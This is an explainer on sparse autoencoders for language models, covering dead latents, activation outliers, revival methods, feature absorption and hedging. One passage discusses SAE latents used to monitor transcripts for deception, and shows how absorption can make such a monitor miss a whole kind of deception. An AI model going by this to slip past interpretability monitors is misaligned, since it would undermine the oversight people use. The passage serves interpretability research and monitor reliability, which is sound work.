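# Detecting dead, absorbed and collapsed latents in sparse autoencoders, and what ablation can show

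## Sparse autoencoders and the ways a latent can be missing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into smaller pieces they can read. A language model handles text as tokens (words or parts of words). At each layer, it computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called the activation. An SAE rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction in the set stands for something a person can name.

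That hope rests on two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) gives as background to work at the AI company Anthropic. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents meaningful concepts as directions in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that the network fits in more of these directions than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, perpendicular to one another. If both are right, the individual coordinates of an activation will mostly not line up with individual concepts, so researchers need a method for finding the directions, and SAEs are a popular one.

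### Encoder, decoder and error term

Write x for the activation. The SAE has a hidden layer, usually much wider than x, and each unit of that layer is a latent. The encoder computes the latents' activations, z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with one row per latent, b_enc is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets many of the results to zero. In the basic design, σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. To compute a latent's activation, the encoder takes the dot product of x with that latent's row (its encoder direction), adds the latent's offset, and applies σ. A latent fires on an input when its activation is above zero and is silent otherwise.

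The decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction, dᵢ. A latent that fires adds its decoder direction to the sum, scaled by its activation, and a silent latent adds nothing. The difference between the original and the approximation is the error term:

e = x − x̂

Rearranged, this gives the decomposition from which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, start:

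x = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + b_dec + e

The last equation holds exactly for every input because e is defined to make it hold, so even a poor SAE satisfies it, but with a large e.

Each latent therefore has two directions. The encoder direction, together with the offset, determines when the latent fires, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The equations don't require the two directions to match, so a latent whose decoder direction represents "starts with S" may fire on only some of the words that start with S.

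### Reconstruction against sparsity

Training has to balance reconstructing x closely against having only a few latents fire on any one input. Without the limit on how many latents fire, a wide hidden layer could pass x through in many ways that would not help a reader understand it. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input.

The older recipe puts both demands into one loss:

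loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared length of the error term. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by λ. Raising λ leaves fewer latents firing and more of x in the error term. Researchers would prefer to penalise L0 itself, but it changes only in whole-number jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. They use L1 instead. However, training could lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design as normalising the decoder directions instead.

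L1 also pushes every active coefficient toward zero, whatever its best value would have been. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces this effect to the same shrinkage seen in Lasso regression. Suppose x is a single direction of length 1 multiplied by a strength a, and one latent has exactly that decoder direction. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, and its minimum lies at z = a − λ/2. The latent's value is therefore too low by λ/2, and the missing part goes into e. If a is smaller than λ/2, the best value is zero, and the latent is silent even though the direction is faintly present in the activation.

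*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) replaces the L1 penalty with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Since k fixes L0 directly, the loss is the reconstruction term alone. This removes the L1 shrinkage, but there is still a tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction, because a smaller k generally leaves more of x unexplained. A ReLU latent is silent when its own score is zero or below, but a TopK latent can also be silent with a positive score, if k other latents scored higher on that input.

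Neither loss has a term for whether a latent matches a concept or fires wherever the concept occurs. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per input, by giving each possible activation its own latent, but such an SAE would be uninteresting. Low error at a given L0 is desirable, but an SAE can achieve it and still have many latents that fire on unexpected inputs.

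### Features and latents

The literature uses the word "feature" for two different things. Templeton and colleagues use it for the concepts that a model represents and also for the units of the SAE's hidden layer, and Marks and colleagues likewise write of "SAE features". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, separate the two, and their usage is the safer one here. A feature is an idealised concept that the model represents in its activations, whether or not the SAE has anything that corresponds to it. A latent is one unit of the SAE. A model may represent a feature for which the SAE has no latent, and an SAE may have latents that correspond to no feature in particular. (How far models really consist of features in this sense is an open matter. The definition borrows its confidence from the linear representation hypothesis.)

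If "feature" refers to both a concept and a unit of the SAE, "the feature is inactive" could mean that the concept is absent from the text or that the unit's value is zero. Most mistakes in interpreting inactive latents come from assuming that a zero value means the concept is absent.

Chanin and colleagues describe an SAE latent that appears to detect words starting with S. It fires on many of them, and anyone browsing its activations would label it "starts with S". But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the language model can correctly name that word's first letter when prompted. So the feature is present and in use, but the latent that seemed to stand for it has the value zero.

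Spelling makes a good test case because nobody can dispute that "short" starts with S, whereas labelling a passage as deceptive takes judgement.

### Probes, ablation and reconstruction error

Studying a latent that does not fire requires a way to find its feature without relying on the latent. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier, typically logistic regression, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label such as "starts with S". The probe learns one weight per coordinate of the activation x, and these weights form the probe direction. If an activation points far enough along this direction, the probe predicts that the label applies. A successful probe shows that the information can be read linearly from the activation, but not that the model uses it.

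A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most k inputs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to locate the few neurons associated with a concept, and later work applies it to latents. One first picks the k most promising latents, such as those with the largest weights in an L1-penalized probe or those whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and then trains an ordinary probe on those alone. With k = 1, the probe uses the single latent that best predicts the label. This latent is a natural choice for the main latent, the one taken to represent the feature.

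If we treat a main latent as a yes/no classifier that outputs yes whenever its activation is above zero, two standard scores measure how well it does this job. Precision is the share of its firings that fall on true cases, and recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the "starts with S" latent fires on seven of ten S-words, a recall of 70 per cent, though its precision could still be perfect if it never fires on other words.

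Zero-ablation asks what a latent does for the model's output. The experimenter runs the SAE on an activation, sets one latent's value to zero, decodes, adds the original error term back, and lets the language model carry on from the altered activation. The change in some chosen output measure, such as the model's preference for the correct first letter, is the ablation effect. Adding e back matters, because otherwise the SAE's own inaccuracy would change the output along with the ablation. With e in place the whole procedure comes down to one subtraction, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) writes out for a set of latents. For a single latent it is:

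x_ablated = x − zᵢ dᵢ

If the latent is inactive, zᵢ is 0, so the subtraction removes nothing. Mean-ablation, a common variant, sets the latent to its average value over a dataset instead of to zero.

Reconstruction error is the size of the error term, usually measured as the squared length of e averaged over many inputs. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means no better than that guess. The error term itself is a vector that differs for every input, and its direction may carry information that is lost when reconstruction error summarizes a whole dataset in one number.

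### Three questions about a silent latent

If the "starts with S" latent has zero activation on a particular word, how to interpret that zero depends on the answers to three questions.

A latent that has not fired on anything in a long stretch of text is dead, so its failure to fire on this word is not evidence about the word. We can detect dead latents by counting firings, without labels or any idea of what the latent was supposed to mean. The "starts with S" latent passes this check easily.

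Counting how often a latent fires doesn't show whether it fires where it should, because that depends on the feature it is supposed to track, and the SAE contains no list of features. Checking this requires outside labels and a probe, and the labels have to be the right ones. Gurnee and colleagues note that high precision with low recall may mean that a unit tracks something narrower than the concept under test, such as French nouns when the label was French text. A latent like that fires consistently for the narrower concept, and a better label would fix the problem. It is harder to explain why a "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short". No sensible concept covers the S-words but leaves out a handful of arbitrary ones, and people arrive at the description "starts with S, except for 'short'" only by listing the failures.

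When the latent does not fire on a word where we expect it to, the model may not represent the first letter at that layer for that word, in which case the latent's zero activation is correct. A probe can help to rule this out. If the probe finds the S direction in the activation x while the main latent is at zero, the direction must come from the decoder directions of other latents, from the constant b_dec, or from the error term, because these are the only other terms in the exact decomposition of x. For "short", Chanin and colleagues trace it to a latent that fires on variants of that one word and whose decoder direction also contains some of "starts with S". They call this feature absorption and attribute it to the sparsity objective, which penalizes two firing latents more than one.

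Missing a first letter does no harm, but misses matter more when people use latents as detectors, as they do. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, lists probes for monitoring transcripts among the applications of SAE features (called latents here). Templeton and colleagues found latents that respond to deception, power-seeking and bias, and a monitor could raise an alarm whenever one of them fires. They caution against reading too much into the existence of such latents, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying, so an alarm may be false. Absorption may also cause the monitor to miss deception, because the deception latent can be zero when another latent represents the feature instead.

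The usual ways of vetting a latent would not necessarily catch this. People label latents largely by reading the texts on which they fire most strongly, and those never include texts on which the latent doesn't fire. For each latent they examine closely, Templeton and colleagues aim to show that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active and that intervening on the latent changes the model's behaviour accordingly. A latent could meet both standards and still fail to fire on a good part of the texts where the concept is present.

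An overall recall figure can also mislead, because absorbed misses are systematic. Karvonen and colleagues describe a "starts with S" latent that might fire on 95 per cent of S-words and fail on an arbitrary 5 per cent. If the misses were random, that might be tolerable in a detector, because it would probably catch a second or third example of whatever it had missed. But a latent that has lost "short" to absorption can have recall close to zero on that word, however high its average. A deception latent with the same defect could reliably detect most kinds of deception and consistently miss one. Chanin and colleagues name bias and deceptive behaviour as the sort of application where this would matter most, but their own evidence comes from spelling, and how often latents for such concepts fail in this way is a separate empirical question.

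## Latents that never fire

A latent counts as dead if it never fires in a chosen stretch of data, called the window. Gao and colleagues use a window of 10 million tokens, following Templeton and colleagues.

A zero count describes the window, and it says less about the latent than the word "dead" suggests. Suppose a latent fires on average once in every 20 million tokens. In a window of 10 million tokens we expect 0.5 firings. If the firings are independent of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is

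P(no firing) = e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

The count will therefore mark this latent as dead more often than not, although it does fire. A window of 60 million tokens would raise the expected number of firings to 3 and lower the probability of a zero count to about 0.05. In general, seeing no firings in N tokens rules out, with about 95 per cent confidence, only firing rates above about 3 per N tokens. For the 10-million-token window, that limit is about one firing per 3.3 million tokens.

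Assuming that firings are independent is also optimistic. A latent for a rare subject may fire many times in one document and then not again for a long time. If our latent's firings come ten at a time, in one document per 200 million tokens, its average rate is the same, but a 10-million-token window misses it with probability about 0.95.

Whether a latent looks dead also depends on which texts are in the window. A latent for legal citations will look dead in a window of children's stories. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, train SAEs on the vectors that a search system computes for medical texts and queries, one vector per text. They call a latent dead if it fires on nothing in the training corpus or the training queries. In one of their SAEs, with 3,072 latents, about 167 are dead. To describe what a latent means, they require it to fire on at least five passages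 and five queries, and to be among the 20 strongest on at least one text kept for evaluation. For an SAE of this size, 2,379 latents qualify on the medical corpus used in training, and between 1,779 and 2,336 qualify on five other collections. The other collections are smaller, so part of that drop may come from having fewer texts rather than different ones. Still, several hundred latents that are not dead fail this modest test for being usable.

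It is therefore better to record how often each latent fires than just whether it is dead. A death rate means little without the window over which it was measured.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Write wᵢ for a latent's encoder direction and pᵢ for its pre-activation, the value that the encoder computes before applying σ. For the squared reconstruction error on one input, the gradients for the latent's two directions are

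∂loss/∂dᵢ = −2 zᵢ e

∂loss/∂wᵢ = −2 (e · dᵢ) σ′(pᵢ) x

When a latent is inactive on an input, zᵢ is zero, so its decoder direction gets no gradient. If it is inactive because pᵢ is negative, the slope σ′(pᵢ) is also zero, so its encoder direction gets no gradient either. A TopK encoder blocks the gradient in the same way for latents outside the top k. Healthy latents are also inactive on most inputs, but they get gradients from the inputs on which they fire. A dead latent has no such inputs, so the ordinary loss never changes its weights, however large the error term is and however well the latent's decoder direction would fit it. It can fire again only if other parameters change.

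### Death before training begins

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that, in the worst cases, most latents were dead before the first training step. They had started from the hypothesis that latents die because something goes wrong in training.

One study trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer in each of several language, vision, protein and genomic models, using the same architecture, number of latents, sparsity and range of learning rates. The share of dead latents ranged from under 5 per cent to over 95 per cent. It was almost zero for the language model GPT-2 and 72 per cent for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins. Within the protein model ESM3, it fell from over 80 per cent in early layers to under 20 per cent in later ones. Since the SAE recipe was the same throughout, this suggests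 that the difference comes from the activations at each layer.

The layers with many dead latents have activations in which a few coordinates are large and nearly constant across all inputs. Suppose one coordinate is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a new latent's encoder weight on that coordinate is −0.01, the coordinate contributes −10 on every input, and the other coordinates are too small to bring the total above zero. With a weight of +0.01, the contribution is +10 and the latent fires on every input. Only a latent whose weight on that coordinate is very close to zero fires on some inputs and not others.

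The general version splits the activation into its mean over the data, μ, and the rest. At initialization the offsets are zero, so the pre-activation is

wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The first part is a constant shift and the second varies with the input. Simon and colleagues measure which part dominates with the ratio γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖s‖, where s is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations. A latent is dead if its shift is more negative than its largest upward swing over the N samples examined. For random encoder directions, and if the varying part is normally distributed, the expected share of such latents is

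P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ), with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is roughly how many standard deviations the largest of N samples reaches, about 4.26 for N = 100,000. At γ = 8, about the value for the ESM3 layer they study most closely, the formula gives 30 per cent. Since N is the window size, the formula also shows how much a longer window would change the result. With N = 10 million, C rises to about 5.2, and the share falls only to 26 per cent. At γ = 2, the same increase in N lowers the share from 1.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent. So when outliers are mild, most latents that seem dead would fire in a longer window, but when outliers are severe, few would.

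In a TopK encoder, latents can also die because those with the largest positive shifts fill all k places on every input. The approximate dead fraction becomes Φ(t_k − C/γ), where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) and n is the number of latents. As γ grows, the dead fraction for ReLU levels off near 50 per cent, since about half of all random directions point away from the mean. For TopK it approaches 1 − k/n, which is 99.2 per cent when k = 64 and n = 8,192.

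On artificial activations with γ set by hand, latent deaths rose steadily with γ. Across 454 layers from real models, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that layers with higher γ always had higher initial death rates.) The formula somewhat overpredicts ReLU death in some layers because real activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and an occasional extreme input activates a latent that the formula counts as dead.

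Removing the proposed cause is a better test than correlation. Their SAEs subtract a learned offset from each activation before encoding and add it back after decoding. Initializing this offset at the centre of the activations cancels the constant shift. With no auxiliary loss in either condition, this reduced the share of latents dead at initialization from 83 per cent to near zero on ESM3 and from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent on AlphaFold3. Even with this change, 73 per cent of latents on the genomic model Evo1 were dead at initialization and about 58 per cent were dead after training. Nearly all the variation in Evo1's activations lies along 4 of 4,096 directions, so only latents aligned with those few can enter the top k. Rescaling the activations to equalize variance across directions removed these deaths.

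Training can in principle correct the shift without such help by learning the offset, but only slowly. On artificial data with γ = 20, the latents that had died because they were never among the top k revived within about 200,000 steps, as the activations of the selected latents shrank. Latents with negative pre-activations revived only as the offset approached μ, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. When Simon and colleagues froze the offset, the latents with negative pre-activations never recovered. At γ of 30 and above, the share of dead latents stayed at 75 to 90 per cent over the same period.

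This explains high death rates in protein and vision models better than it explains dead latents in language models. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents for every language model in their set. In large SAEs on language models, however, Gao and colleagues describe latents that stop firing during training, with a larger share dying in larger SAEs. High learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can cause such deaths even after a healthy start, but Simon and colleagues do not analyse deaths from sparsity pressure in detail.

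### Resampling, ghost gradients and the auxiliary loss

Since the ordinary loss can't move a dead latent, researchers have added procedures that can.

Resampling replaces the weights of dead latents. At intervals during training, one counts firings, lists the dead latents, and looks for inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. The dead latents then get new weights that point toward directions in which the error is large, and training resumes. A latent fires on some inputs and receives gradients if its new direction is useful, but otherwise it may die again before the next round.

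Ghost gradients keep the old weights and supply an artificial gradient. Training computes an extra reconstruction from the dead latents and backpropagates through it. The dead latents need nonzero values in this computation, because with their real value of zero the equations above would again give a zero gradient. The artificial gradient gradually turns the dead latents toward directions that would help with reconstruction, until they begin to fire in the ordinary computation.

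The auxiliary loss, which Gao and colleagues use, gives the dead latents a task of their own, to reconstruct what the living latents have missed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, spell out the settings. At each training step:

1. Mark as dead the latents that have not fired within the window.
2. Compute the error term e left by the ordinary reconstruction.
3. Among the dead latents, keep the k_aux largest pre-activations and set the rest to zero. The usual choice for k_aux is half the number of coordinates in x.
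4. Decode these values into ê, an attempt to reconstruct e.
5. Add a multiple of ‖e − ê‖² to the loss, scaled down by the number of dead latents divided by k_aux when that ratio is below 1.

With 768 coordinates, k_aux is 384, and if only 96 latents are dead the auxiliary term counts at a quarter of its full weight.

According to Simon and colleagues, the auxiliary loss applies ReLU to the dead latents' pre-activations before reconstruction, so a latent whose pre-activation is always negative gets no gradient from this loss either. Latents that are dead only because they lose the TopK competition do get a gradient from it, but on artificial data they revived about as fast without it. The loss helped instead by preventing many later deaths, which happen when the winning latents' activations shrink and some fall below zero. It made a large difference at moderate γ but helped much less at γ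 of 30 or more, where most of the dead latents had negative pre-activations from the start.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a different mismatch in Matryoshka SAEs, which must reconstruct the activation from the first 128 latents alone, then from the first 512, and so on up to the full set. The standard auxiliary loss trains every dead latent on the error of the full SAE, but a dead latent among the first 128 should be trained on the much larger error that those 128 leave. The two researchers therefore computed a separate auxiliary loss for each group. This reduced the number of dead latents, most clearly at low L0, but did not eliminate them.

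### Revival as a test of the dictionary

Each of these repairs also works as a diagnostic test. If a revived latent lowers the reconstruction error, the error term had contained a regularity that no living latent was capturing, so the SAE's dictionary (its set of decoder directions) was incomplete.

Error usually falls with further training, so the test needs a control, which is a copy of the same SAE trained for the same number of further steps without revival and compared at the same L0. Even then, lower error than the control shows only that the new direction helps reconstruction. The direction might correspond to a feature, a mixture of several features, or a finer division of something the SAE already covered. If error is no lower than the control's, the result is harder to interpret, because the dictionary may have been complete or the procedure may have failed to reach the dead latents,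 as the auxiliary loss does when their pre-activations are always negative.

Gao and colleagues report that dead latents make reconstruction substantially worse, which fits the idea that those latents could have represented something useful. Simon and colleagues give more detail about what is lost, although they prevented deaths instead of reviving latents. On artificial data with γ = 40, centring the activations cut the reconstruction error by a factor of about ten and raised the average cosine similarity between the SAE's latents and the true feature directions from 0.38 to 0.97. On ESM3, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that detected them well. For an SAE with 8,192 latents, centring raised the count from 73 to 127.

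More living latents can't be the whole reason for that gain. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents covered 100 concepts, more than the uncentred SAE with four times as many latents. If about 75 per cent of the larger SAE's latents were dead, as in the training run that Simon and colleagues show for the same model, the two had about equal numbers of living latents. Centring evidently improved the living latents as well, probably because fewer of them represented the constant shift.

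Bouchacourt and Brison used an auxiliary loss that revived thousands of dead latents, but search results did not improve. Search quality did not change noticeably on the medical corpus used for training. On five other collections, each tested at two settings of k, it fell in three of the ten comparisons and stayed about level in the other seven. Bouchacourt and Brison do not report reconstruction error for the revived SAEs, so the revived latents may have captured something real that did not help search. A drop in the number of dead latents is weak evidence of a better dictionary unless another measure also improves.

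### How many latents are dead

Early large SAEs had many dead latents. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 SAE by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own experiments that year, up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures. When they used the auxiliary loss and initialized each latent's encoder direction to match its decoder direction, only 7 per cent of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead, though that is still more than a million.

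In later experiments, the number of dead latents depended heavily on the settings. Bouchacourt and Brison trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on vectors from Google's Gemini embedding model and counted dead latents with and without the auxiliary loss. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals over three training runs.

| Latents allowed to fire (k) | Dead without auxiliary loss | Dead with auxiliary loss |
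|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 ± 156 (29.4%) | 38 ± 116 (0.4%) |
| 128 | 1,296 ± 148 (14.1%) | 184 ± 153 (2.0%) |
| 256 | 374 ± 72 (4.1%) | not reported |

Without the auxiliary loss, fewer latents die as k rises, as we would expect if many of them die because their activations don't rank in the top k. The effect of the auxiliary loss is far larger than the variation between runs. The exact figure of 38 is less reliable because its interval is wider than the number itself, and three runs are too few to show whether k = 64 ends with fewer dead latents than k = 128.

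Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used artificial activations built from features they had chosen, and counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire over 1 million samples. Dead latents became more common at an L0 of 15, especially in Matryoshka SAEs, even with an auxiliary loss. These latents still fired occasionally, but at intervals much longer than 1 million samples.

The rarest feature in the artificial data occurs with a probability of about 0.0005, or about 500 times in a million samples, so a latent that fires less than once in a million samples is not properly tracking any feature. On ordinary text, a latent that fires so rarely might be an accurate detector for something very rare, like the latent that fires once in 20 million tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the dead latents in their experiments appear because training has settled into a poor solution. Among their other designs,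 standard L1 SAEs had no problem with dead latents as long as the penalty rose gradually at the start of training, and SAEs that select their latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over, never had any.

### What a zero count leaves open

We can't tell from a firing count which feature a dead latent would have represented, or whether the SAE represents that feature anyway. A latent might be dead because its initial direction pointed the wrong way and it never learned anything, or because other latents came to cover every input on which it used to fire. In the second case the SAE has lost a unit but perhaps no information. The count is zero in both cases and ablating the latent won't distinguish them, so we need a probe for the suspected feature.

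A latent with a healthy firing count may be no more useful than a dead one. In layers with strong outliers, the latents most closely aligned with the mean fire on every input, so their firing carries no information about the text. The "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short" also has a healthy firing count, but its failure is subtler.

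## Absorbed and collapsed latents: what goes wrong and why

Feature absorption requires two features in a hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues say that a general feature f₁ and a specific feature f₂ form a hierarchy if f₁ is present whenever f₂ is. For example, f₁ could be "starts with S", which is true of many tokens, and f₂ could be "is the word 'short'". Under absorption, the latent for f₂ also includes f₁'s direction, and the latent for f₁ does not activate wherever f₂ is present.

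A dead latent usually means that training has failed somewhere. Absorption can appear when training works exactly as intended, because it lowers the loss.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues prove this for two ReLU latents without offsets. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation x is f₁ + f₂ with probability p₁₁, f₁ alone with probability p₁₀, and zero otherwise. The weights depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

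| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Specific | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

At δ = 0 each latent matches one feature, and at δ = 1 absorption is complete. If x = f₁, the general latent has activation 1, the specific latent has activation 0, and the SAE returns f₁. If x = f₁ + f₂, then

z₁ = (f₁ − δf₂) · (f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ

z₂ = f₂ · (f₁ + f₂) = 1

x̂ = (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

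The specific latent adds exactly as much of f₁ as the general latent leaves out. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ, and the reconstruction term gives training no reason to prefer one value over another. The L1 penalty does. The activations sum to 2 − δ when both features are present and to 1 when f₁ is alone, so the average is

sparsity cost = p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This falls steadily as δ rises, provided the two features sometimes occur together. With p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, it falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1. L0 instead stays at 0.30 for every δ below 1, because the general latent still fires weakly, and drops to 0.25 only when absorption is complete.

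Absorption still lowers the sparsity penalty if we weight each activation by the length of its decoder direction. The weighting matters because the specific latent's decoder direction grows longer than 1 as δ rises, which real SAEs prevent or penalize. With the weighting, the penalty on an input with both features is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. The total penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.27, a smaller reduction than without the weighting.

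The proof compares only SAEs within this one family of weights. It shows that full absorption beats the clean solution, so the clean solution can't be the optimum, but it doesn't show which solution training reaches.

### What small trained SAEs learn

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature (the general one) occurred with probability 0.25, and the other three with probability 0.05 each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features (the specific one) occur only together with the general one. As in the example above, the two now occurred together with probability 0.05, and the general feature occurred without the specific one with probability 0.20. The general latent now fired only when the specific feature was absent,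 and the specific latent's decoder direction became the sum of the two features. The SAE still represented the other two features perfectly.

In that experiment every feature had strength 1 whenever it was present. Two variations relaxed the setup. In one, the strength of the general feature varied from input to input. In the other, the specific feature occurred with the general one 95 per cent of the time and on its own the other 5 per cent. Sample activations from both:

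| Variation | General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying strength | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 95% co-occurrence | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption, in which the general latent still fires alongside the specific one, but too weakly. The numbers fit the δ calculation well. If decoder directions have length 1, a specific latent with activation 1.27 adds 1.00 of the specific feature and about 0.78 of the general one, since 1.27² ≈ 1.00² + 0.78². The general latent supplies the missing 0.22. When the general feature weakens to 0.90, the general latent needs to supply only 0.12. At 0.75, the specific latent already adds slightly too much, and the general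 latent doesn't fire, since its activation can't be negative. An absorbing latent fixes the ratio between the two features, so the SAE needs the general latent to correct the output whenever the real ratio differs.

In the 95 per cent case, the specific latent has absorbed only about a third of the general feature. More absorption would worsen reconstruction, because the latent wrongly adds about 0.3 of the general feature when the specific feature occurs alone.

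Partial absorption matters less when the only question is whether a latent fires. In the 95 per cent case, checking this gives the right result for the general latent on every input in the table. But treating the latent's activation as the strength of the feature gives an error of a third when both features are present, and a monitor with an alarm threshold of, say, 0.7 would miss those inputs.

The L1 penalty isn't necessary for any of this. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch so that k latents fire per input on average. Their data had ten independent features with probability 0.15, a general feature with probability 0.4, and a specific feature with probability 0.6 whenever the general one was present. An average input therefore contains 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14 features. They set k to 2, so a clean SAE with one latent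 per feature would exceed its budget. Full absorption saves one latent on 24 per cent of inputs and brings the average down to 1.90, just inside the budget. The trained SAE showed a clear absorption pattern. (A caption in the paper gives k = 12, presumably a slip, since that would put no pressure on 12 features.)

Tying an SAE, which means forcing its encoder and decoder directions to match, prevents absorption in the simplest case. In the δ family, the general latent's encoder and decoder directions are equal only if f₁ − δf₂ = f₁, which means δ = 0. *Broken Latents*, a post on toy SAEs, reports that tied SAEs recover hierarchical features perfectly when they have at least as many latents as features. With fewer latents, they again learn mixtures of features.

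### Splitting and composition

Researchers knew about feature splitting before they described absorption. In feature splitting, a narrow SAE has one latent for a general feature, while a wider SAE may have several more specific latents. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Each latent is interpretable, and together they cover "starts with L". Chanin and colleagues regard this kind of splitting as mostly harmless.

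*Tree SAE* (2026) illustrates a more troublesome kind with latents for "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question", but none for punctuation marks in general. Someone searching for a general punctuation latent would at least find that none exists. Absorption is more misleading because it leaves a latent that seems to represent the general concept but misses some cases. In the paper's example, a latent for female names doesn't activate on "Lily" because another latent specializes in that name.

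Composition, in which an SAE has a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle", is different from both kinds of splitting and doesn't need a hierarchy. *Broken Latents* describes an SAE with eight latents trained on four independent features. Of the four spare latents, two died, one duplicated another latent, and one represented two features at once. When both features were present, that latent fired and the latents for the individual features didn't. So even when no feature implies another, a spare latent can keep other latents from firing on their features, if firing one latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than firing two.

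### Hedging

An SAE can also have too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on a general and a specific feature. As before, the general feature occurred alone with probability 0.20 and together with the specific feature with probability 0.05. The latent represented a mixture of the two rather than the general feature alone, with about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one. They call this feature hedging.

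Here it is the reconstruction term that does the damage. Let the latent's encoder and decoder directions both be f₁ + cf₂, scaled to length 1. The average squared error is then

error = 0.30 − [0.20 + 0.05(1 + c)²] / (1 + c²)

A pure general latent (c = 0) has an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at about 0.038, when c ≈ 0.24, which is close to the mixture the trained SAE learned. Being slightly wrong on every input adds less error than missing the specific feature entirely. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the specific feature never occurs without the general one, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often. If the two features are merely correlated, the mixture does cause extra firings, and a strong enough penalty removed the hedging in one such experiment.

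Hedging adds some of the specific feature to both the encoder and decoder directions of a general latent, whereas absorption subtracts the specific feature from the encoder direction only. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso use this difference to measure hedging in real SAEs. They add 64 latents to a trained SAE, continue training, and measure how far the old decoder directions move along the new ones, compared with an otherwise identical SAE without the additions. Absorption by the new latents should not move the old decoder directions, so the researchers attribute the movement to hedging. In a separate case study, they add one latent, which comes to fire on CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that loses most of the style-sheet component tracks the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link to style sheets.

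In experiments on the language model Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer showed much more hedging than wider ones, though some hedging remained even at 65,536 latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that absorption instead increases as SAEs become wider and sparser, with both ReLU and TopK encoders. Making an SAE narrower will therefore tend to reduce absorption but increase hedging.

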